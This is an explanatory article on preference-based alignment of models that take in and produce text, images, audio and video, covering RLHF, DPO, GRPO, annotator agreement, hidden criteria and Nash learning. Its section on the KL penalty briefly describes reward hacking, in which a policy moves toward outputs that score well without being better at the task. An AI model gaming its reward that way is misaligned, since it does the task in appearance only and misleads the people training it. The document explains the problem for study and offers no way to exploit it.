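# Aligning full-modal models with human intentions: preferences, rewards and reinforcement learning beyond text

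## Full-modal models and how preference training works

A full-modal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model meant to take in and produce text, images, audio and video. Each of these kinds of data is called a modality. Papers also call these models all-modality, omni-modal or any-to-any models, and *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines them as models that accept input and generate output in any modality. Aligning such a model with human intentions means training it to produce what people asked for. For example, a video should show the requested scene, and a spoken answer should fit the recording the user supplied. Developers worked out the main alignment methods on text chatbots. Those methods learn from people's choices between two answers or from automatic checks of an answer. They usually adjust the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces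 outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones.

Taking in several modalities and producing them are separate abilities. A model that takes in several modalities but answers only in text is "full-modal in input". Such a model may have to interpret a video's images and sound, but developers can train its text output much as they train a chatbot's. A model that answers with video often generates its output in a different way, and people judge that output by different criteria.

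### How developers build them

Most of these models are built around a large language model. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the prevailing design, in which an encoder for each non-text modality feeds the language model through a connector. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, rows of numbers that represent what each part of the picture contains. The connector, often a single projection layer, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. For example, the developers of LLaVA, an early open model for images, first aligned the output of an image encoder, CLIP, with the word vectors of a language model, Vicuna. They then trained the combined model to follow instructions about pictures.

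Encoders handle only input. One way for a model to output images or sound is to represent every modality as tokens. In a language model, tokens are short pieces of text from a fixed list. An image tokeniser converts a picture into tokens from a similar list of visual pieces. The model can then generate a picture the way it generates a sentence, one token at a time, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Meta's Chameleon model handles text and images this way from its first stage of training.

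Developers can also attach a separate generator to the language model, and the language model then passes it a description of what to make. Many generators turn random noise into an image, a sound or a video over a series of small steps. Diffusion models remove a little of the noise at each step. In flow matching, a closely related method, the generator moves the noise towards data along a learned direction. The design matters for alignment because the training formulas below need the probability of each output. A model that writes tokens computes that probability explicitly, but it is not easy to get from a generator that starts from noise.

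### What current models accept and produce

The products of late 2026 do not meet the full definition. The table gives the inputs and outputs of four models, one of them in two versions, as listed in OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), and Google Cloud's *Google models* and *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
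|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | text, images | text |
| Gemini 3 Pro | text, images, audio, video | text |
| Gemma 3n (open model) | text, images, audio, video | text |
| Gemini Omni Flash, model card | text, images, audio, video | video with audio |
| Gemini Omni Flash, developer preview | text, images, video | text, video |

Only Gemini Omni Flash produces anything other than text. Google DeepMind presents it as a step towards models that can create anything from any input, "starting with video", and admits that complex motion and consistency across a series of edits remain difficult. Written answers contain no motion, so preference methods for text did not need to account for it. The June 2026 developer preview limited clips to ten seconds. By November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) had announced fifteen-second clips.

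Google still relies on specialised models for other outputs, and Google Cloud lists separate ones for images, live speech, text-to-speech and music. Gemini 4 Live, introduced in Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, holds spoken conversations and begins to reply within 0.39 seconds. Google's most advanced general model, Gemini 4 Argon, can analyse charts and pick out details in long videos, according to a Google announcement reported in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. OpenAI has followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes for documents, code and scientific work.

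Alignment research has the same emphasis as the products. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* focuses much more on models that understand images, video and audio than on models that generate them. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from systems that are full-modal only in their input, if at all, and it applies only indirectly to models that respond with images or sound.

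### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before preference training, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good responses to prompts token by token. This training objective does not rank one acceptable-looking response above another, so it may not teach the model that a fluent description of an object missing from a photograph is a bad answer.

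Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the ranking. Ji and colleagues divide RLHF into preference modelling and policy optimisation. The "policy" is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing outputs.

Preference modelling begins with comparisons. Suppose a user asks for a short video of a dog catching a red ball on a beach, with the sound of waves. The policy makes two clips. Clip A shows a red ball but has a crackling soundtrack, while clip B has clean sound but shows a blue ball. An annotator picks A. The resulting record, called a binary preference, contains the prompt, the two clips and the choice, but not the reason for it.

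From many such records developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r, as a prediction of how well people would like the response. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between scores matters.

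Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The loss for each record is −log P(chosen over rejected), using natural logarithms. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so the less probable choice changes the scores more. A reward model for video has to process the clips themselves. If the accompanying text alone predicts which response people prefer, the model may learn to rely on it and ignore picture and sound.

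In policy optimisation, the policy produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that the average score rises. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. With x for the prompt, including any image or recording, and y for the response, the quantity to maximise is:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and does so best on outputs like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can move toward outputs that score well but are no better at the task, which is known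 as reward hacking. A larger β makes reward hacking less likely but also leaves less room for real improvement.

The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO usually also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward at each point. The algorithm uses these estimates to measure whether an output did better or worse than expected.

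### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form: each response keeps its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and a constant rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

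where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so c(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards. What is left is a loss that involves only the policy and its frozen copy:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β × log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)))

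for a record in which A is the preferred response. Minimising this loss makes the policy raise the probability of A relative to B, compared with where both stood at the start. The data are the same as for a reward model. The documentation of align-anything, a software library from the team behind the *Align Anything* paper, asks for chosen and rejected responses in both cases, whereas the PPO stage needs only prompts because the policy writes its own responses as it goes.

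DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, but in its basic form it learns only from responses already in the dataset. It also still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that one number per response accounts for people's choices.

### Group relative policy optimisation and rule-based rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, a text model that reasons at length before it answers. GRPO drops the value model of PPO. For every prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, and the algorithm scores each output against the rest of its group:

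advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four answers to a question about a chart is right and earns a reward of 1, and the other three are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

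Dividing by the standard deviation can make tiny differences in reward count as much as large ones. Four videos with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1, 1, −1 and 1, just as they would with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. When the rewards come from a reward model and small gaps between them are mostly noise, GRPO can train on that noise as strongly as on real differences in quality.

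GRPO in its basic form also gives every token in an output the same advantage. A wrong answer to the chart question may contain nine sound steps and one misread bar, but the update makes all ten less likely. Working out which parts of an output led to the reward is called credit assignment. Some developers address this problem with process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* gives the example of VisualPRM, a reward model that scores each step of reasoning about an image.

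The chart example used a rule-based reward, which comes from a fixed check and needs no model of human judgement. A typical rule awards 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and another may add a small amount if the response follows a required format. Such rewards cost little and do not depend on an annotator's taste, but they require a check that someone can write in advance. It is much easier to write a program that compares a number read off a chart with the correct figure than one that decides whether a dog runs naturally. Developers can also combine the two sources of reward. The survey reports that Seed1.5-VL, a model for images and text, pairs RLHF with rewards from automatic verifiers.

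### Three questions for full-modal models

These formulas don't refer to text. The prompt can include a photograph and the response can be a video, so Ji and colleagues call both PPO and DPO modality-agnostic. But it may not be enough to collect preference pairs in every modality and train as before, for reasons that lead to three questions.

In December 2024, Ji and colleagues, a group centred on Peking University, were early in asking whether binary preferences and rules can capture intentions that have several dimensions or priorities. They argued that a choice between two responses already mixes considerations such as style and correctness, and that each further modality adds more, until it becomes hard to tell from the choice what was wrong with the losing response. In the beach example, the preference for clip A doesn't record its crackling soundtrack as a fault. A reward model can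 in principle learn the importance of sound from other comparisons, given enough pairs that differ mainly in sound and annotators with similar priorities. The group's own answer was to collect language feedback, written critiques of responses with suggestions for improving them, alongside preferences in a dataset that spans all four modalities. Another possibility is a rubric, a fixed list of criteria against which a judge checks the response one by one. Rules pose a similar difficulty, because adding several checks together requires weights, and somebody has to decide how many points a clean soundtrack is worth relative to a ball of the right colour.

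A reward for a full-modal model has to combine criteria that apply to every modality, such as whether the response does what the prompt asked, with criteria that apply only to some. For example, temporal consistency, meaning that objects do not change or vanish between moments without cause, applies to video but not to photographs. Training a separate reward model for each modality would respect these differences, but the scores would have no common scale, because Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model. A score of 2 from a video model would not necessarily indicate the same quality as a 2 from an audio model. A single reward model for all modalities avoids separate scales, but it may learn mainly what the modalities have in common or what dominates its training data.

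The algorithms above work unchanged for a model that answers in text, where the difficulty is making the reward depend on the model's visual and audio input. Image and audio outputs require changes to the algorithms themselves. A generator that starts from noise does not readily provide the probabilities that PPO, DPO and GRPO use, and a group of videos for every prompt takes far more compute to generate than a group of sentences. Credit assignment is also harder, because when a clip with speech, music and moving pictures receives one low score, the fault may lie in any of them or in the timing between them.

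## Collecting human judgements on text, images, audio and video

A reward model learns from records of people's choices, so errors and gaps in those records carry over into the reward. When Ji and colleagues surveyed the public preference data in 2024, they found mostly text and images, little video or audio, and no dataset that covered all four. They built one, align-anything-200k, and measured how much annotators agreed on it. Agreement was clearly higher for text than for any other modality, though the test doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the modality itself.

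### The align-anything-200k dataset

The dataset covers eight tasks, each defined by its input and output types. In three, a model answers in text about an image, a video or an audio recording. In another three, it makes an image, a video or a sound from a written description. The remaining two are text conversation and a task with text and images in both the input and the output. No task has a model produce video and sound together, and *VA-Judger* (2026) uses separate preference data for that case.

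The group took prompts from 24 existing datasets and used models such as GPT-4o to rewrite them so that they tested what matters in each modality, such as movement over time in video. They then collected responses from 27 models and had annotators compare the responses in pairs.

Three criteria apply to every task. Prompt adherence is whether the response contains what the prompt specified, so a response with a blue ball fails if the prompt asked for a red one. Rule conformity is whether the response is consistent with logic and physical law, which a ball hanging in mid-air would violate. Information richness is how much relevant detail the response contains.

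Other criteria apply only to some tasks. Annotators judge text on clarity, and images, video and audio on aesthetics, which for audio means sound without noise or distortion. They also judge audio on consistency, meaning smooth transitions and a steady tone. When a response combines text with images, they check that the two match. For video, they also judge temporal consistency, content coherence (whether the parts of the clip make sense together) and natural motion.

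A response receives a score from 0 to 3 on each criterion, with a written reason. It also receives language feedback, made up of a critique and a suggested "refinement". The group later trained models on this feedback.

GPT-4o helped human annotators label the text and image tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped them with video and audio. The labels therefore mix human and machine judgement, and some differences between modalities in the data may come from differences between the two models.

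### The agreement test

To measure consistency, Ji and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of responses from each task and had 10 annotators compare them, with and without language feedback. The table shows the percentage agreement and the criteria each task adds to the three shared by all tasks.

| Task | Added criteria | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | clarity | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 1.2 |
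| Text and image to text | clarity | 62.5 ± 7.3 | 70.5 ± 3.4 |
| Text to image | aesthetics | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 2.2 |
| Text and image to text and image | clarity, aesthetics, cross-modal consistency | 62.7 ± 7.7 | 68.3 ± 2.1 |
| Text and video to text | clarity | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 67.2 ± 1.8 |
| Text to video | aesthetics, temporal consistency, content coherence, motion naturalness | 60.8 ± 4.6 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |
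| Text and audio to text | clarity | 61.8 ± 6.9 | 68.6 ± 2.4 |
| Text to audio | aesthetics, audio consistency | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 58.7% is not far above chance. Without feedback, agreement on text conversation is at least ten points higher than on any other task. The other seven tasks lie within five points of each other, and their margins of error are mostly wider than that, so their order means little. Agreement is also low when the model answers in text about a picture or a recording, which suggests that the output modality is not the only difficulty.

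Ji and colleagues do not define the statistic. It may be the share of annotator pairs who chose the same response, or the share of choices that matched a reference label. Any such label may have come from an AI model, since the paragraph on the test is headed "Human and AI Agreement Analysis".

### What lower agreement means for a reward model

The practical effect of the drop can be illustrated with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the percentage is the chance that two annotators choose the same response, and suppose every pair of responses divides annotators in the same proportion, with a share p preferring the more popular one. Two annotators agree when both choose the popular response or both choose the other:

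agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For text, an agreement of 73.2% gives p = 0.84, a split of about 84 to 16. For text-to-audio, an agreement of 58.7% gives a split of about 71 to 29. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores, log(p / (1 − p)), is 1.66 for text and 0.89 for text-to-audio. With language feedback, the gaps are 1.71 and 1.19.

When the gap is smaller, more labels favor the less popular response. One annotator picks the more popular response in 84% of text pairs but only 71% of text-to-audio pairs. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of five annotators picks it in 85% of text-to-audio pairs, so a developer would need about five labels per text-to-audio pair to match the reliability of one label per text pair.

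These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the percentage measures how often an annotator matches the more popular answer, then p is the percentage itself and the gaps shrink to 1.00 and 0.35. Some pairs also probably divide people more than others. An agreement of 58.7% could equally come from a set in which everyone agrees on 17 pairs in 100 and splits evenly on the other 83. Extra annotators wouldn't help with those 83 pairs, because there is no majority to find, and a developer might do better to discard the pairs. A developer could distinguish these cases from the votes on each pair, but not from the average alone.

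### Harder modalities or harder comparisons

The eight tasks differ in their prompts and models as well as their modalities. In any modality, annotators agree less often when two responses are close in quality. The text responses came from models of very different ability, including Alpaca-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. For the task with text and images in both the prompt and the response, Ji and colleagues list only Chameleon-7B, and two responses from one model may be hard to tell apart.

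Agreement also varies widely within text. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, cite earlier agreement rates of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for judgements of the helpfulness and harmlessness of text, and 60% for music. They warn against comparing such figures directly, but the 63% is close to what Ji and colleagues report for images.

Broukhim and colleagues also compared text and audio ratings of the same content. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, and converted the two candidate responses in each to audio with a text-to-speech system. One group of participants read the responses and another listened to them, and each group gave about nine ratings per response. Reliability was no lower for listeners. The researchers measured it with an intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when ratings mostly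 reflect who is rating and near 1 when they mostly reflect the response. For a single rater, it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text. For the average of the whole panel, it was 0.81 in audio and 0.74 in text. Neither difference was statistically significant.

However, readers and listeners preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is noise, since two panels of readers would also disagree on close pairs, and readers and listeners agreed more often when one response had a clear lead. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the statistical model fitted significantly better when the effect of modality could vary between prompts. Readers and listeners disagreed far more often on prompts that made sense only with the preceding turn of the conversation (68%) than on self-contained ones (35%).

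The second result may matter more to developers than the first, because converting text datasets to speech is a common way to obtain audio preference data, and the original labels may not describe what listeners prefer. The experiment used synthetic voices reading text written for the screen, so it provides little evidence about music or sound effects. It would also be hard to repeat with pictures, because a picture and its description rarely have the same content.

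The question annotators are asked also matters. In a test for *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose between an image that matched the prompt and a more typical-looking image that did not. They were told to ignore realism and beauty unless the prompt asked for them. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for images, although these pairs had a correct answer by design. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports kappas of 0.41 to 0.45 when people chose between two captions for a sound clip. If both options are equally popular overall, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 70 to 72%, compared with 61.8% for text answers about audio in align-anything-200k.

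Close pairs and broad questions therefore probably explain a good part of the drop that Ji and colleagues found. Their test cannot show how much of it is due to modality.

### Why written feedback might raise agreement

Language feedback raised agreement by five to eight points on the seven tasks with images, audio or video, and by 0.9 points on text. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to the detail in the feedback, which is plausible because an annotator who has to describe the soundtrack is less likely to overlook a crackle.

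A less favourable explanation is possible because the paper does not make clear whether each annotator wrote a critique before choosing or read one that others had also read. Ten people who read the same critique may converge on its verdict even if it is wrong. *The LLM Effect* (2024) documents a similar effect among experts who labelled the topics of transcripts. Their labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone, and 71.5% when they could see the model's suggestions. The researchers concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts.

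The small gain on text counts somewhat against anchoring, since a shared critique should also make annotators agree more on text. But annotators may rely on a critique more when they find a pair difficult. A fairer test would have annotators write critiques independently and would show some of them a deliberately mistaken one. Until someone separates the two effects, the higher percentages are weak evidence that the labels are closer to what users want.

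### InterMT and judgements of whole conversations

Align-anything-200k treats each response separately, but people often ask for a picture and then for changes to it. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on multi-turn conversations. Its team overlaps with the one behind align-anything-200k, and its data contain only text and images.

AI models simulated the conversations from 15,604 opening questions, writing both the follow-up questions and the answers, and using tools to generate, edit or retrieve images for the answers. This produced about 52,600 conversations with an average of 5.33 images each. Annotators supplied 32,459 sets of preference judgements on these conversations.

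They judged at two levels. For each turn they scored four criteria from 0 to 3: the match between text and image, visual quality, coherence with what came before, and text quality. For the whole conversation they scored five more:

- awareness of context
- helpfulness and completeness
- recognition of the crucial steps in the task
- the match between text and images throughout
- coherence of style

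They also chose the better of two turns and the better of two conversations. Comparing conversations can reveal faults that no single turn contains. If a user asks for a lesson on drawing a cat and the model says to colour it before sketching its outline, the lesson fails even if each picture is good.

Agreement on the nine criteria ranged from 80.6% to 86.3%, which is well above the figures for align-anything-200k but not comparable with them. Two rules reduced disagreement: annotators could withdraw items that were highly subjective, beyond their knowledge or nearly identical, and reviewers returned annotations with low consistency to be redone. Percentage agreement can also look high on a four-point scale when most responses get the same score. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a judge, gave the same text-quality score as people 83% of the time, but the correlation between its scores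 and theirs was only 0.17.

InterMT also includes written feedback. Agreement rose by 4.6 points for crucial steps, 4.4 for the match between text and image within a turn, and 1.7 for visual quality. *InterMT* describes the improvement as 5–10 points, which is more than its figures support.

### Choices in designing the annotation

Scoring each criterion separately takes annotators more work than giving one overall preference. A five-turn conversation in InterMT requires 25 scores before any comparison. Scores on different criteria may also overlap. Chen and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.81 between visual quality and the match between text and image. They inferred that people need to perceive each modality clearly before they can judge how the modalities fit together, but a halo effect, in which an attractive picture lifts all its scores, would produce the same pattern. Instead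 of scoring each criterion, annotators for *Omni-Reward* (2025) name the criteria on which one response beats the other.

Developers can also ask people to rank responses. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), people order eight responses from best to worst. Each ranking implies 28 pairwise preferences, though these are not independent judgements.

If the form has no option for a tie, annotators who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses are recorded as preferences. If ties are allowed, developers must decide how to handle them, since the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for them. Some projects collect ratings and convert them into preferences, counting a small difference as a tie. Broukhim and colleagues found that the right cut-off depends on the modality. When readers preferred one response, their ratings of the two differed by 42 points out of 100 on average, compared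 with 28 for listeners. A cut-off suited to text would count many real preferences about audio as ties.

Audio and video also take time to play, and annotators usually have to hear or watch the responses one at a time. In the speech experiment, a comparison took 136 seconds, compared with 79 for text. Participants in both groups favoured the response that came second, so the order has to vary between annotators.

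AI labels are cheaper, but their quality depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found about 60% agreement between AI and human scores on single turns and much less on whole conversations. When five models had to choose the better of two turns or conversations, they matched people's choices only 50–55% of the time on average. These models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better. Broukhim and colleagues propose using AI ratings only to decide how many people should judge each pair. A single person's rating matched the full panel's verdict on 76–78% of prompts where the AI ratings of the two responses were furthest apart, but on only 49–52% where they were closest. Assigning extra annotators only to the close cases would save about a third of the cost on the prompts sorted this way.

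Every dataset also reflects the people who labelled it. Ji and colleagues had 45 experienced annotators and acknowledge that the group lacked diversity. Chen and colleagues employed 30 full-time workers, and the speech experiment recruited participants in the United States. Experts also disagree with each other. For *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), experts who compared research reports containing text and images agreed 69.8% of the time.

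Annotators are rarely the people who made the request, and they may not know what the user wanted. PRISM users rated the answers to their own questions, so their ratings can be compared with those of outsiders. In the speech experiment, outside readers' ratings were on average within half a point out of 100 of the users' ratings. Listeners rated the same answers about seven points higher than the users had.

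## What a single preference label loses

A binary preference label doesn't record why an annotator preferred one output. A reward model can sometimes learn from many labels how much each criterion matters, but this becomes difficult when annotators apply different criteria or when users want to prioritize one criterion over another.

### Hidden criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the criterion an annotator used. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training averages over hidden context according to the Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response, and the trained scores rank responses in exactly this order. The proof assumes unlimited data,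 equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

Suppose 60% of annotators judge clips only by picture and 40% only by sound. Clip A has the best picture and the worst sound, clip B is the reverse, and clip C is good on both. The average value in the table weights the picture and sound scores by the share of annotators who care about each.

| Clip | Picture | Sound | Average value | Borda count |
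|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Clip A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, and C wins most of its comparisons with B. Bradley-Terry training gives scores of about 0.27 to A, 0 to C and −0.27 to B. The reward model therefore ranks a clip with unusable sound above one that nearly everyone would find satisfactory.

A better algorithm cannot fix this using the same labels. If clip C scored 0.5 on both criteria, it would have the lowest average value of the three, but every annotator would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has.

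Averaging does little harm when hidden context acts as random noise that affects every response in the same way. They showed that the Bradley-Terry ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Occasional lapses of attention may therefore matter less than a hidden criterion that consistently favours some responses. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on the users' choices removes advice that a minority badly needs.

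Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset of text conversations. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance on helpfulness. It scored the more helpful of two ordinary responses higher only 49.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on all the data.

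A partial remedy is to train reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. This method works without a record of which criterion each annotator used, but it doesn't show which criterion caused the conflict.

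A split vote is also ambiguous because it may come from two camps with firm, opposite views or from people who have no preference and guess. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no estimator can distinguish such cases from anonymous binary labels. Letting annotators abstain provides some of the missing information.

### The same problem in direct preference optimisation

DPO's loss is derived from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it averages preferences in the same way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard DPO assumes that everyone has the same preferences and often skews the model towards the majority's preferences.

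*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in image generators. When the overall winner of a pair is worse on one criterion, DPO still makes the whole image more likely, including its weakness. The researchers replaced the single label with a list that records a win, loss or tie on each criterion, and gave the generator this list as an extra input during training. Clip A in the beach example would have a win for the ball and a loss for the sound. After training, a user can ask for a win on every criterion.

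With this method, two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion outperformed the baselines while using only 18% and 3% of the training data. The method also did better with only conflicting-criteria pairs than ordinary DPO did with randomly chosen pairs. Conflicting pairs evidently contain useful information that one label hides. They are not mistakes in themselves, because people may reasonably accept a weaker composition to get the right subject. Other pairs can teach the model that composition matters too.

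### Cycles and Nash learning

Annotators who use different criteria can also produce majority preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose a third of annotators judge three clips by prompt adherence and rank them A, B, C. Another third judge by picture and rank them B, C, A, and the rest judge by sound and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a pattern voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

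Each clip wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these comparisons gives the clips equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true proportions, and more data of the same kind would not close the gap.

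*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also shows that when at least three annotators rank responses partly at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. That result doesn't show how common cycles are in real preference data, where some responses are plainly better than others. A cycle among poor responses would also do little harm, because a well-trained policy would rarely produce them.

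Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores altogether. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses, y and y′, and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises, over all π, the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

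Here P(π preferred to π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. For the three clips above, the equilibrium is to produce each one a third of the time.

The equilibrium is also more stable than a choice based on scores. Munos and colleagues describe a similar cycle with three types of people in nearly equal numbers. If one type goes from slightly rarer than the others to slightly more common, a policy that only maximises reward switches from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium shifts only a little. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this switch less abrupt.

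During training, the policy and an opponent each write a response to the same prompt. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the policy's response. In the main version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. The best blend won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF baseline, while the others won between 28% and 56%. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't fair because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

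The method also needs a second response for every update, and the preference model has to process both. A reward model can evaluate eight outputs with eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, which requires a lot of computation if the outputs are videos. The blend also works on next-token probabilities, so a generator that starts from noise would need another way to produce the opponent.

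The equilibrium also doesn't give each person the response that suits them, because users receive one of the three clips at random. Liu, Long and colleagues found that, without a penalty for drifting, Nash learning mixes responses only when no single response beats every other by a majority. In the earlier 60–40 example, clip A beats both other clips, so Nash learning too would choose the clip with bad sound.

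### Strict priorities

Sometimes a user wants a second criterion to count only when two outputs tie on the first. For example, a safe video should be preferred to one that shows how to hurt someone, however well the harmful one is shot. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

If an annotator follows a strict order, the labels contain little information about the lower criteria. A lower criterion such as sound affects the choice only when the two clips tie on everything above it. A developer with separate scores for each criterion could instead add them up, with larger weights for the more important ones. With five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3 in whole numbers, a weight of 1 on the lowest lets it contribute up to 3 points. To preserve the strict order, one point on the next criterion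 must outweigh those 3, so its smallest whole-number weight is 4. Together these two can contribute up to 15 points, so the third needs a weight of 16, and the remaining two need 64 and 256.

With such weights, small errors on the top criterion can outweigh real differences on the lower ones. If a reward model's score on the top criterion is off by a quarter of a point, the total shifts by 64 points, while the three lowest criteria combined can shift it by at most 63. Shrinking all the weights in proportion does not help. If one point on the top criterion is worth 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, a full 3 points on the lowest criterion is worth 3/256, which corresponds to a preference of 50.3% to 49.7%. Reducing the sampling error to the size of that effect would take about 29,000 comparisons.

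Reward models usually produce continuous scores, so two responses can differ on the top criterion by an arbitrarily small amount, and no finite weights are large enough to guarantee that criterion priority. A more complicated formula doesn't help. Suppose a single score f(t, s) gave criterion t strict priority over criterion s, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For every value of t, f(t, 1) would have to exceed f(t, 0), leaving an interval between them. Intervals for different values of t could not overlap, since any response with a higher t must outscore any response with a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that lies in no other interval. But a continuous scale has more values than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

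A developer can keep the scores separate and compare them in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out the mathematics of this approach and points out that even a tiny gain on the first criterion outweighs a large gain on the second. Few users would give up the soundtrack for an imperceptibly redder ball. The approach is also hard to carry out exactly, because a developer would have to find all the policies that are best on the first criterion and then search among them for the best on the second. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness before helpfulness in text models, describes this as infeasible for language models and approximates it with specially constructed preference pairs.

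### Safe RLHF-V

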